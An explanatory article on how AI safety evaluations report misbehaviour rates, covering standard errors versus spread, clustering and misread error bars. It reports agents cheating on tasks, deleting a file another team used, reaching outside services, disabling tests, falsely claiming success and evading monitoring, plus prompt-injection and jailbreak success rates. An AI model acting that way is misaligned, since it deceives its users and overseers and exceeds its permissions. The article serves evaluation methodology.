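# Reporting variation between episodes, as well as averages, in AI safety evaluations

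## The average, its margin of error and the spread of outcomes

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI system does something its developers or users would not want, such as helping with a crime, deceiving the person it works for or sabotaging a task. Most of these systems are large language models, which produce text and, if they have access to tools, take actions on a computer. A model can respond differently to the same request because the software chooses each word partly at random. Evaluators therefore run it many times, count the violations and publish the average, sometimes with a margin of error. The margin of error describes how precisely they know the average. It does not measure how much runs differ from one another, which a customer who plans to install the system may also need to know.

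### From scenarios to a single rate

Evaluators begin with a set of scenarios, each of which is one prompt or task environment, such as an office inbox in which the system comes across a plan to replace it. An episode is one complete run of the system on a scenario. At the end of the episode, a judge, often a second language model with written criteria, records 1 for a violation and 0 for none. The misbehaviour rate is the average of these verdicts. Terms vary between organisations. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a scenario a task and an episode a trial, and runs several trials of each task because outputs vary between runs.

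Some judges grade episodes on a scale, and a threshold then turns the grades into a rate. Anthropic's Bloom, a tool that generates evaluations for a chosen behaviour, scores each episode out of 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. Its headline figure is the share of episodes that score 7 or more, so a 7 and a 10 count the same.

An evaluation might run 200 scenarios 50 times each, for 10,000 episodes in all. If the judge records 100 violations, the misbehaviour rate is 1.0%.

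### Measures of spread and measures of precision

The standard deviation is the typical distance between individual results and their average. Its square is the variance, which is easier to use in formulas because variances from independent sources add. The standard error is the typical error of the estimated average. For n independent results, it equals the standard deviation divided by √n.

*On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) illustrates the difference with blood sugar readings from 36 people. The average is 106 mg/dL and the standard deviation is 30, so about 95% of the people should have readings between 46 and 166, which is within two standard deviations of the average. The standard error is 30/√36, or 5. If researchers repeated the study with new groups of 36, their averages would typically differ from the true average by about 5 mg/dL.

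A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the average, here from 96 to 116. The 95% means that if many teams each drew their own sample and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

A prediction interval is a range for future results. Francq, Lin and Hoyer (2019), in *Confidence, prediction, and tolerance in linear mixed models*, give the formulas for results that follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. With S for the standard deviation and t for a multiplier close to 2, they are:

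- confidence interval for the average: average ± t × S × √(1/n)
- prediction interval for the next single result: average ± t × S × √(1 + 1/n)

The 1/n in both formulas accounts for the error in the estimated average. The extra 1 in the prediction interval accounts for the next person's difference from that average, which a larger study does not reduce. The table applies the formulas to Habibzadeh's figures and to an imaginary study a hundred times larger with the same average and standard deviation.

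| | 36 people | 3,600 people |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 30 | 30 |
| Standard error | 5 | 0.5 |
| 95% confidence interval for the average | 96 to 116 | 105 to 107 |
| 95% prediction interval for the next person | 44 to 168 | 47 to 165 |

The standard error and the confidence interval express inferential uncertainty, which shrinks towards zero as data accumulate. The standard deviation expresses outcome variability, which more data do not remove. The prediction interval reflects both, so it narrows a little as data accumulate, but only to a minimum width. Whittle, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, find the same limit when they predict children's lung capacity, because differences remain between similar children however many the researchers measure.

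A larger sample helps to reveal the spread, although it cannot reduce it. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, trained many copies of one learning program on simple simulated tasks. On one task, about 5% of the copies performed very badly. A researcher who ran only ten copies would have about a 60% chance of seeing none of the bad ones, and in that case would overestimate the average and underestimate the variation. On another task, most copies scored near −450 and some near −250, so the average of about −425 described hardly any of them.

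When verdicts are 0 or 1, the average fixes the standard deviation, because the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the misbehaviour rate. At 1.0% the variance is 0.0099 and the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points. A prediction for one episode is not much use, since "no violation" will be right 99 times in 100. It makes more sense to predict the total for a batch, much as *Introducing prediction intervals for sample means* (Contini, Spence and Stanley, 2024) constructs intervals for the result of a whole future sample. If every episode independently has a 1% chance of a violation, a customer who runs 1,000 episodes should expect about 10 violations, with a 95% prediction interval of roughly 4 to 17.

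The confidence interval for the test is much narrower. If all 10,000 episodes are independent, the standard error is 10 percentage points divided by √10,000, or 0.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about 0.8% to 1.2%. Running four times as many episodes would halve the interval's width but hardly change the customer's range of 4 to 17.

### Miller's framework

Much of the current advice on error bars for AI evaluations goes back to *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), in which Miller complained that developers reported scores as a contest for the highest number and seldom tested whether the differences exceeded chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Miller first in its account of recent work on evaluation statistics, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's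 methods from two models to many.

Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The score on question i has two parts:

score = x + ε

Here x is the model's average score on that question over infinitely many attempts, and ε is the random difference between a single attempt's score and x, which averages to zero. In a safety evaluation, the questions are scenarios and x is the scenario-level rate. If a scenario produces violations in 10% of episodes, x is 0.10, and ε is 0.90 in an episode with a violation and −0.10 in an episode without one.

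Write σ² for the variance of ε on a given question. With one attempt at each of n questions, the variance of the estimated average is

(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ from each other. E[σ²] is the variance between attempts at the same question, averaged over all questions. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. Miller recommends printing it in brackets beneath every score, with the number of questions alongside.

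For verdicts of 0 or 1, σ² is x(1 − x), and the two parts always add up to p(1 − p). In the example, they total 0.0099 whether the 200 scenarios are all alike or very different, so a reader cannot work out from the published rate how much each part contributes.

### Several episodes of the same scenario

The division matters when evaluators run a scenario more than once. Fifty episodes of one scenario share whatever makes that scenario easy or hard, so they provide less information about other scenarios than 50 episodes of 50 different ones. Miller warns against pooling all the answers and computing a standard error as though they were independent. That method produced the interval of 0.8% to 1.2%.

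The remedy is a clustered standard error, a technique from social science that Miller applies to tests in which questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. The calculation multiplies together the deviations from the overall average for every pair of results within a group, adds up the products, divides by n² and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. If results in a group tend to be high together or low together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. On data from Anthropic's models, the clustered figure was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP, a reading-comprehension test, 1.88 times for MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times for a third test, RACE-H.

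Episodes of one scenario form a group in the same way, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also treats repeated answers to a question as a group. When all groups are the same size, there is a shortcut called the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes from survey statistics. The design effect is the factor by which the variance of the average grows. It equals 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of episodes per scenario and ρ is the correlation between episodes of the same scenario. For 0/1 verdicts, ρ is Var(x) divided by p(1 − p). The table shows the effect of three values of ρ on the example.

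| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent episodes | Standard error (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 0.1 | about 1,700 | 0.24 | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.3% to 3.6% |

The rate is 1.0% in every row. In the last row each scenario either always or never produces a violation, so two scenarios account for all 100 violations, and the other 49 episodes of each scenario add no information. The table uses Wilson intervals, which stay between 0% and 100%. *Scoring Metrics*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's manual for its testing software, Inspect, recommends them for 0/1 scores, particularly when samples are small and rates are near 0 or 1. The usual interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, would extend below zero in the last row. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that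 averages of many independent values follow a bell curve. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that error bars based on the theorem are usually far too narrow on small benchmarks.

All this assumes that the 200 scenarios represent a wider population. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes measuring performance on a fixed set of questions from estimating performance on the broader universe of similar questions. An evaluator who cared only about these 200 scenarios could leave out Var(x), and in the last row of the table would know the rate exactly. Most readers of a safety evaluation care about situations the test did not include, so the wider interval is usually the right one.

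None of these intervals accounts for errors by the judge. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* points out that standard error bars reflect only sampling noise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated that ordinary standard errors, which ignore the choice of judge and the wording of prompts, were 53% to 70% smaller than corrected ones in applications to safety and political ideology.

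### What resampling averages away

Repeated episodes still have a use in Miller's framework. If the evaluator answers each question K times and takes the average of the K scores as the score for that question, the luck of individual attempts partly cancels. The variance of the overall average becomes

(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

In Miller's example, questions range evenly from impossible to certain, so x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of x is 1/2 and the average of x² is 1/3, which makes Var(x) equal to 1/3 − 1/4, or 1/12. The average of x(1 − x) is 1/2 − 1/3, so E[σ²] is 1/6. With one attempt per question, the total variance is the sum of the two, 1/4. With two attempts, the contribution from E[σ²] halves to 1/12 and the total falls to 1/6, a cut of one third. Four attempts cut the total by half, and six cut it by five ninths. No number of attempts can cut it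 by more than two thirds, because the 1/12 from differences between questions remains.

By the same arithmetic, if ρ is 0.1, the standard error is 0.70 percentage points with one episode per scenario and 0.24 with 50. Another 50 episodes per scenario would only reduce it to 0.23, so the evaluator needs more scenarios to reduce it much further. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) applies the formula to a harm rate, with 200 prompts and eight responses to each.

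Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. Miller had given no data on how much resampling helps, so Wang measured both kinds of noise for many pairs of models. When two models answer the same questions, the prediction noise in the difference between their scores is typically larger than the data noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing the models question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduced the standard error of the difference from about 6 percentage points to 1 or 2.

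"Noise" is a fair word when the aim is to find out which of two models is better, but in a safety evaluation part of that noise is the system's behaviour. Suppose that a scenario produces 5 violations in 50 episodes. Resampling replaces the 50 verdicts with their average, 0.10, and the standard error is then calculated from 200 such values. The contribution from differences between episodes falls to one fiftieth of its former size, although the system is as erratic as before. Miller's formulas are correct for their purpose, which is to estimate the average precisely, and they do this by averaging out those differences.

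Another way to remove the variation is to lower the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its choice of words is. Miller advises against doing this just to shrink the standard error. In a true-or-false test at temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every x becomes 0 or 1. In the evenly spread case, Var(x) then rises from 1/12 to 1/4, and resampling cannot reduce it. The effect on a safety test of this kind would be worse, because a scenario with violations in 10% of episodes at the normal temperature would show none at temperature zero.

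Evaluators who have run each scenario K times already have the data they need to report variation. In the example, they could publish a list of the 200 scenarios with the number of violations out of 50 beside each. Readers could still compute the 1.0% average, and they could also see whether the violations came from a hundred scenarios or from two. Each count would give only a rough estimate of that scenario's violation rate, since 5 violations in 50 episodes are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 4% to 21%. Miller's appendix gives formulas for estimating both parts of the variance from repeated runs, to help plan the size of later tests. Inspect averages repeated runs of a scenario by default before it computes most statistics, but UK AISI documents settings that keep every individual score.

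NIST reports that a group of language models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Breaking down the variation showed that the models' results on a single problem were more consistent for tables than for logic, but that their performance varied more between table problems than between logic problems.

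## What published safety evaluations report

Many of the headline figures that evaluators published in 2026 came without a confidence interval, and readers learned neither how precisely the evaluators knew the average nor how much episodes varied. An interval would have shown only the precision of the average, though readers can mistake it for a measure of variation between episodes.

Most public data on the safety of AI models come from the developers' own tests (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Developers publish the results in system cards, long documents that accompany the release of a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on safeguards and on dangerous capabilities (biological, chemical, cyber and the ability to speed up AI research). A percentage in a system card may therefore be a success rate on a dangerous task or a rate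 of violations, and the reader has to check which. Mowshowitz's review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), concentrated on what was new and skipped most of what looked as expected. A reader with less time will probably take away even less, perhaps one rate per test.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about safety that an outsider could verify or refute. Safety claims can be loosely worded. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), "safer than its predecessor" means that a model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Anthropic defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm and how severe the harm would be, but then reduces this to a yes-or-no question of whether the model did the right thing for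 a given input. A rate calculated from yes-or-no answers leaves out severity, so evaluators who want to convey it have to report it separately.

### Gray Swan's tracker

The security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests, on 1 December 2026. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and separate reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data.

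The Reward Hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. An agent here is a model that works through a task on its own using software tools. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

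Gray Swan's score is the share of runs (episodes) in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 1.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and the four open-weight models ranged from 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest scores were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

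The tracker's front page shows these scores as percentages without intervals. Gray Swan has also calculated intervals, and Faisal calls them wide, quoting 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. That range starts just above the score of GPT-6.2 Sol and ends just below that of Gemini 4 Neon, Google's best-scoring model. The test clearly separates Opus 5.5 from Grok 4.7, but the order of models near the top is much less certain.

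The number of episodes used for each score is less clear. Faisal reports 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Some scenarios probably have several variants. If each had only one, every model would have 125 episodes and every score would be a multiple of 0.8%. Astra's score fits that pattern, as one violation in 125 episodes, but 4.1% and 62.8% do not.

The interval for Opus 5.5 does not show how its cheating was distributed. If it is a 95% interval, 140 independent episodes, each with a 4.1% chance of cheating, would produce one about as wide. So would 25 scenarios in which Opus 5.5 cheated about 20% of the time in five and never in the other twenty, if Gray Swan had run each scenario often enough to know those rates well.

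The published averages set some limits on how cheating was distributed across scenarios. Each score is the mean of 25 scenario-level rates, so those rates must add up to 25 times the score. For Astra the total is 20%, so all the cheating could have occurred in a single scenario. For Fable 5.2 the total is about 103%, so cheating must have occurred in at least two scenarios, because one scenario can contribute at most 100%.

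| Model | Published rate | Fewest scenarios that could account for it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1, with cheating in 20% of episodes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2, one of them with cheating in every episode |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 16, nearly all with cheating in every episode |

At the other extreme, each model could have cheated at the same rate in all 25 scenarios. A company that wants to use Fable 5.2 for one kind of work would care a great deal which extreme is closer to the truth. According to Faisal, Gray Swan publishes its data for each model and each environment, which partly answers this question. But an environment contains two or three scenarios on average, so its figure can still hide a scenario in which the agent nearly always cheats.

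For its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, Gray Swan instead reports the chance that a single attempt to get past the safeguards succeeds. On the chemical test, this is 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. An attacker can usually try again, and Faisal notes that these safeguards weakened under sustained pressure.

A third benchmark covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page. Faisal reports a success rate of 94.3% over 15 attempts against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. This is presumably the share of cases in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded, since no whole number of successes out of 15 equals 94.3%. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of about 17% per attempt would produce the same figure. A reader who compared 94.3% with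 another model's rate for single attempts would badly misjudge the difference between the models.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to make models break their rules. It reports 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%). Of the 4,508 people who took part, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. An earlier competition that Gray Swan (2025) held with the UK AI Security Institute produced 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts (3.4%), across 22 models and 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. With millions of attempts, the ordinary confidence interval around such a rate would be very narrow, but it would show almost nothing about which models or behaviours the successes came from.

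### Audits of cheating by governments and others

In July 2026, UK AISI published an analysis of cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. A second language model monitored for cheating by reading each whole run, including the tested model's reasoning and every action it took, and marking whether the model had gone outside the permitted scope or done something the rules explicitly prohibited. The institute checked this monitor against examples of cheating that people had identified, but warned that it may still miss some cases and advised readers to treat the rates as lower bounds. A confidence interval does not account for these errors by the monitor.

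*GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi, gives counts as well as percentages. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 60 and GPT-5.5 in 54. The rate was 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Readers can use the counts to calculate an interval. If the 475 runs were independent, the 95% Wilson interval for GPT-5.4 would be about 11% to 17%. It would probably be wider if they included several runs of the same task.

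The count adds one for each episode, although the episodes differ greatly. Some models submitted a guess as their answer. In another case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way to complete it until it wrote and ran code that reached internet services outside the institute's systems. This set off a security alert, but the institute found no damage or leaked information.

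The choice of denominator can matter as much as the choice of unit. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks and found that 37.1% of successful runs involved cheating when the models had no instruction against it. Models passed 41.5% of their runs on average but only 26.1% without cheating, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs. Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1% with a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. Part of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of successful runs and the second is a share of all logs.

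For its review of cheating by agents, NIST reused old test data in which the number of samples varied by task and model. Staff confirmed each reported case by hand, but NIST warns that its tool could have missed others. It asks readers to treat the figures as what the tool detected, not as absolute claims about how any model behaves.

Kouremetis tested 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts: one without a warning, one with a short instruction not to cheat, and one that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Each model attempted each task once under each prompt, for a total of 1,518 runs. This design covers many combinations with few runs, but a single run per combination can't show how often a particular model cheats on a particular task, or separate differences between tasks from chance. Across all models, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest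 prompt, but it rose for four models. Each model had only 23 runs under each prompt, so one extra violation would raise its rate by 4.3 percentage points, and some of those increases could be due to chance.

| Source | What the headline rate counts | Scenarios and episodes | What else readers can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, cheating test | Runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios | 25 scenarios, five repeats of each variant | Intervals and results by environment |
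| Gray Swan, competitions | Successful attempts to break a model | 5.7 million attempts | Share of participants who succeeded |
| UK AISI, hacking tests | Runs with attempted cheating | 475 runs of GPT-5.4 | Kinds of cheating, and a warning that rates are lower bounds |
| Kouremetis | Successful runs that involved cheating | 23 tasks, one run per model and prompt | Results under three prompts |

### How common it is to give no uncertainty

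In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) reviewed published evaluations of AI tools for hiring and employment and found that 75% of results had no estimate of variability. Only one of the 21 common fairness metrics they examined could express uncertainty as a probability. The review concerns whether tools treat groups of applicants fairly and does not cover misbehaviour by AI agents, so the 75% figure may not apply to safety evaluations.

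Its explanation of why the omission matters does apply here. Under a common rule of thumb, a hiring process is unfair if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. Suppose the ratio between the two rates averages 0.85. The average passes, but some individual outcomes fall below 0.80. In an illustration by Wilson and colleagues, more variation around the same average makes a harmful outcome over 60% more likely. If the average is 0.75, extra variation makes a harmful outcome less likely, because more outcomes rise above 0.80.

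The other 25% of results may not show how much outcomes differ either. Wilson and colleagues list confidence intervals among the tools for describing randomness between similar cases, so a paper could count as reporting variability even if it reports only how precise its average is.

This evidence suggests that a headline rate most often appears as a bare percentage, and next most often as an average with an interval around it. There is little evidence about safety evaluations in particular. Wilson and colleagues' systematic count covers another field, and the safety examples come mostly from government institutes and outside testers. Rates could be reported differently in developers' system cards.

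### What official guidance tells evaluators to report

If evaluators followed the official advice of 2026 more closely, their reports would contain more intervals, mostly around averages. The most detailed statistical advice is in NIST AI 800-3, which NIST summarises in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. NIST AI 800-3 tells evaluators to estimate accuracy, the average share of correct answers, and to state whether the estimate applies to a fixed set of questions or to the larger population of similar ones.

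The correct confidence interval depends on whether a result is meant to describe only the questions in the test or a larger population of similar questions. NIST shows that the ordinary standard error gives a valid interval for the larger population but one that is too wide for the test questions alone. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the test questions even when it is unclear from the same data which would do better on similar ones.

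NIST also demonstrates a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, on results from 22 language models. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. It often yields narrower intervals but requires more assumptions. On a test of advanced science questions, it showed that the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels poorly predicted which questions were hard for them. The same analysis of a safety test could show which scenarios produce the most violations. NIST treats these estimates, and its breakdown of variation between and within questions, as helpful context for the accuracy figure.

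A companion document, NIST AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, covers how to run benchmarks in practice and describes the practices as voluntary. NIST invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who study the reliability of AI agents told NIST that accuracy alone is not enough and proposed reliability measures to accompany it.

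*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. The network is a group of government bodies whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The document advises outside evaluators to choose the number of test items and repeated trials by weighing statistical power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference, against cost. It mostly covers capability tests. It explicitly excludes the interpretation of results and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it does not explain how to publish a misbehaviour rate.

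The network mentions that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to show that their evaluations have external validity, meaning that the results hold under real-world conditions. A single average could meet that standard for a typical customer and still be very inaccurate for an unusual one.

British advice, such as UK AISI's recommendation of Wilson intervals, is closer to the work of safety testers, but it is also mostly about the average. Inspect Evals advises evaluators who use a language-model judge to compare systems to start with 50 to 100 expert labels, correct the judge's scores against them, and then check whether the confidence intervals are narrow enough to tell the systems apart. This is good advice for choosing between two models, but it does not require the evaluator to report how much the chosen model's behaviour varies between tasks.

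### Reports that already show more

Some evaluators have gone beyond this advice. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 sessions in which people used AI agents to write software, taken from a public dataset and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. The analysis separates severe cases from milder ones. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and severely evaded monitoring in around 2%.

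The study gives examples of severe cases. Some agents added code to a project's main version without authorisation, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it. In one session, an agent updating a set of tests deleted one that it had failed to convert and told the user that the conversion was complete. Readers can use these examples to judge whether a 2% chance of such an event is tolerable, which they could not do with a single figure for "misalignment". Another advantage of the study is that it uses real sessions, although another company's agents may work on quite different projects.

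*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by the evaluator METR, charts 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR scores each incident on two scales: how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. METR gathered the incidents from many sources for a report on frontier risks and adds new ones as it finds them, so there is no total number of episodes from which to calculate a rate. Readers can get some idea of how bad the known incidents were, but they can't use the chart to estimate how often a new deployment would produce one.

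## Experiments on how readers interpret error bars

An error bar is a line that extends above and below an average on a chart. It may show the standard error, which measures how precisely the researchers know the average, or the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results differ, and the line looks the same in both cases. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of error bars in *Nature Methods* in 2012, in which 49% showed the standard error, 42% showed the standard deviation, and 5% had no explanation. In a study of 10,000 people, a standard deviation bar is 100 times as long as a standard error bar, so a reader who mistakes one for the other can badly misjudge the results.

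Scientists have trouble with error bars too. Hofman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which psychologists, neuroscientists and medical researchers positioned error bars on a chart. Most did not understand how the overlap between two bars relates to statistical significance. In another study, researchers and graduate students judged a list of false statements about confidence intervals and, on average, endorsed more than half.

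Those studies tested what people know about the precision of an average. Hofman and colleagues asked whether readers also take a confidence interval as a guide to individual outcomes, and found little earlier work comparing the two kinds of bar on the same data. Decision Science News' *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* summarized their answer as "People confuse a well-estimated mean with a certain outcome".

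### The boulder contest

Participants in the first experiment imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther across ice. The winner would get 250 "Ice Dollars" and the loser nothing. The opponent would use a standard boulder, but participants could rent a special one that usually slides farther. They saw a chart comparing the two boulders, stated the most they would pay to rent the special one, and estimated their chance of winning with each.

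Slides of both boulders followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. The average was 100 metres for the standard boulder and 104 for the special one. The researchers drew 1,000 slides for each boulder and made two charts from the same data:

- In the first chart, the bars were 95% confidence intervals. They extended 1.96 × 15.3/√1,000, or about 1 metre, either side of the average. One bar ran from about 99 to 101 metres and the other from about 103 to 105, with a clear gap between them.
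- In the second chart, the bars were 95% prediction intervals. They extended 1.96 × 15.3, or about 30 metres, either side of the average, so one ran from about 70 to 130 metres and the other from about 74 to 134. They overlapped almost completely.

The prediction interval here omits the 1/n term from the formula given earlier. With 1,000 slides, including it would lengthen the bars by only 0.05%.

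The second chart gives a much better idea of which boulder will win. The special boulder slides 4 metres farther on average, but the difference between single slides has a standard deviation of 15.3 × √2, or about 21.6 metres. The special boulder therefore wins only about 57% of the time. Hofman and colleagues chose this probability because effects of that size are typical in psychology, neuroscience and medicine.

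They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan, then recruited 2,400 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and randomly assigned each person to one of the charts. An attention check required participants to put the chance of winning with the standard boulder at 50%. Excluding those who failed it and 49 people who had taken part in an earlier pilot left 1,743 participants. The results were similar when those who failed the check were included.

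| What participants saw | Average estimate of the chance of winning | Average payment (Ice Dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence intervals | 86% | 80 |
| 95% prediction intervals | 67% | 50 |
| Correct answer | 57% | 17.5 |

The correct payment is the one for a risk-neutral buyer, who cares only about average winnings. The special boulder raises the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, so this payment is 7% of 250, or 17.5. Both groups offered far more. Some of the excess may come from the design, because the slider started at 250 and participants were paid 75 cents whatever they answered.

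The payments make more sense given what participants believed. If the chance of winning were 86%, the boulder would be worth 250 × 0.36, or 90 Ice Dollars. At 67%, it would be worth about 43. The average payments of 80 and 50 are close to those values, which suggests that people paid too much mainly because they overestimated how much the boulder would help.

Mistaking the bars in the first chart for the range of individual slides would explain the high estimates. If the bars did show that range, nearly every slide of the special boulder would beat every slide of the standard one, and the chance of winning would be close to 100%. In the second experiment, close to 100% was the most common answer among people who saw confidence intervals. The average of 86% may therefore combine answers from people who made this mistake fully, partly or not at all.

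Hofman and colleagues plotted their own results twice, once with standard errors and once with standard deviations, so that their readers would not make the same mistake. The difference in payments was 0.57 standard deviations. If payments followed bell curves, a random person from the confidence interval group would offer more than a random person from the other group about 66% of the time. For the estimated chance of winning, the difference was 1.29 standard deviations, and the same calculation gives about 82%. The choice of error bar therefore had a large effect on average, but the two groups' answers still overlapped substantially.

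### Extra information in the caption

In principle, a reader who knows the sample size can get the same information from either chart. Multiplying the length of the confidence intervals by √1,000, or about 32, gives the spread of individual slides. Hofman and colleagues suspected that even sophisticated readers wouldn't do this, so they tested whether a fuller caption could replace the calculation. About half the participants in the first experiment saw a caption that described only the bars in their chart, and the others saw one that gave both kinds of interval.

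The fuller caption reduced the gap in payments from 30 Ice Dollars to 18. People who saw confidence intervals offered 72 on average, and people who saw prediction intervals offered 54. Of the 12 Ice Dollar reduction, 4 came from the prediction-interval group offering more, which took them further from the correct answer.

The caption had a larger effect on the estimated chance of winning, reducing the difference between the groups from 1.29 standard deviations to 0.40. Text can evidently correct much of the false impression a chart creates, at least when people are about to answer a question about it. But the difference between the groups remained statistically significant on both measures, and participants in a paid experiment probably read the caption more carefully than someone leafing through a long report would.

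### Wider axes and animated samples

The second experiment added two displays. One showed the same confidence intervals on the wider vertical axis of the prediction interval chart, which made 4 metres look small. The other was a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation in which each frame shows one randomly drawn slide of each boulder. Viewers can judge the special boulder's chance of winning by watching how often it wins.

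The researchers again recruited 2,400 people, of whom 1,830 passed the attention check. Half the groups saw the original 4-metre difference, and the other half saw a 16-metre difference, for which the chance of winning is about 76% and the correct payment is 65 Ice Dollars.

Participants also did a new task after the chart had disappeared. For each boulder, they placed 100 balls in 20 bins to show where they expected 100 slides to end. The standard deviation of the balls' positions measures how much variation a person expects, without requiring a question about chances of winning. The table gives the results for the 4-metre difference.

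| Display | Average payment (Ice Dollars) | Average spread of the balls (standard deviation, metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% confidence intervals | 88 | about 11 |
| The same, on the wider axis | 70 | about 11 |
| 95% prediction intervals | 52 | about 17.5 |
| Animated samples | 49 | about 17.5 |
| Correct answer | 17.5 | 15.3 |

The balls give the most direct evidence of the confusion. As a group, participants placed the averages correctly whichever display they had seen, so they had understood the main result. But those who had seen confidence intervals made the spread about 28% too small, while the other two groups made it about 14% too large.

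Some participants must have drawn distributions with a spread far below the 11-metre average, and others must have drawn fairly accurate ones. If everyone had imagined a spread of 11 metres around the correct averages, the implied chance of winning would have been about 60%, only three points too high. But the chances that Hofman and colleagues calculated from each person's balls closely matched the much higher chances that people had stated.

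The wider axis reduced payments from 88 to 70 but did little to correct beliefs about individual slides. It slightly changed the stated chance of winning and the spread of the balls, and had no detectable effect on the chance implied by the balls. Perhaps a smaller gap on the screen makes people less enthusiastic without teaching them much about the variation.

With the 16-metre difference, people who saw prediction intervals or animated samples came close to the correct payment and the correct chance of winning. People who saw confidence intervals still overestimated both. Their estimate of the chance of winning was only 3 percentage points higher than with the 4-metre difference, because it already had little room to rise. The other two groups' estimates rose by 10 points, about half the true increase of about 19 points.

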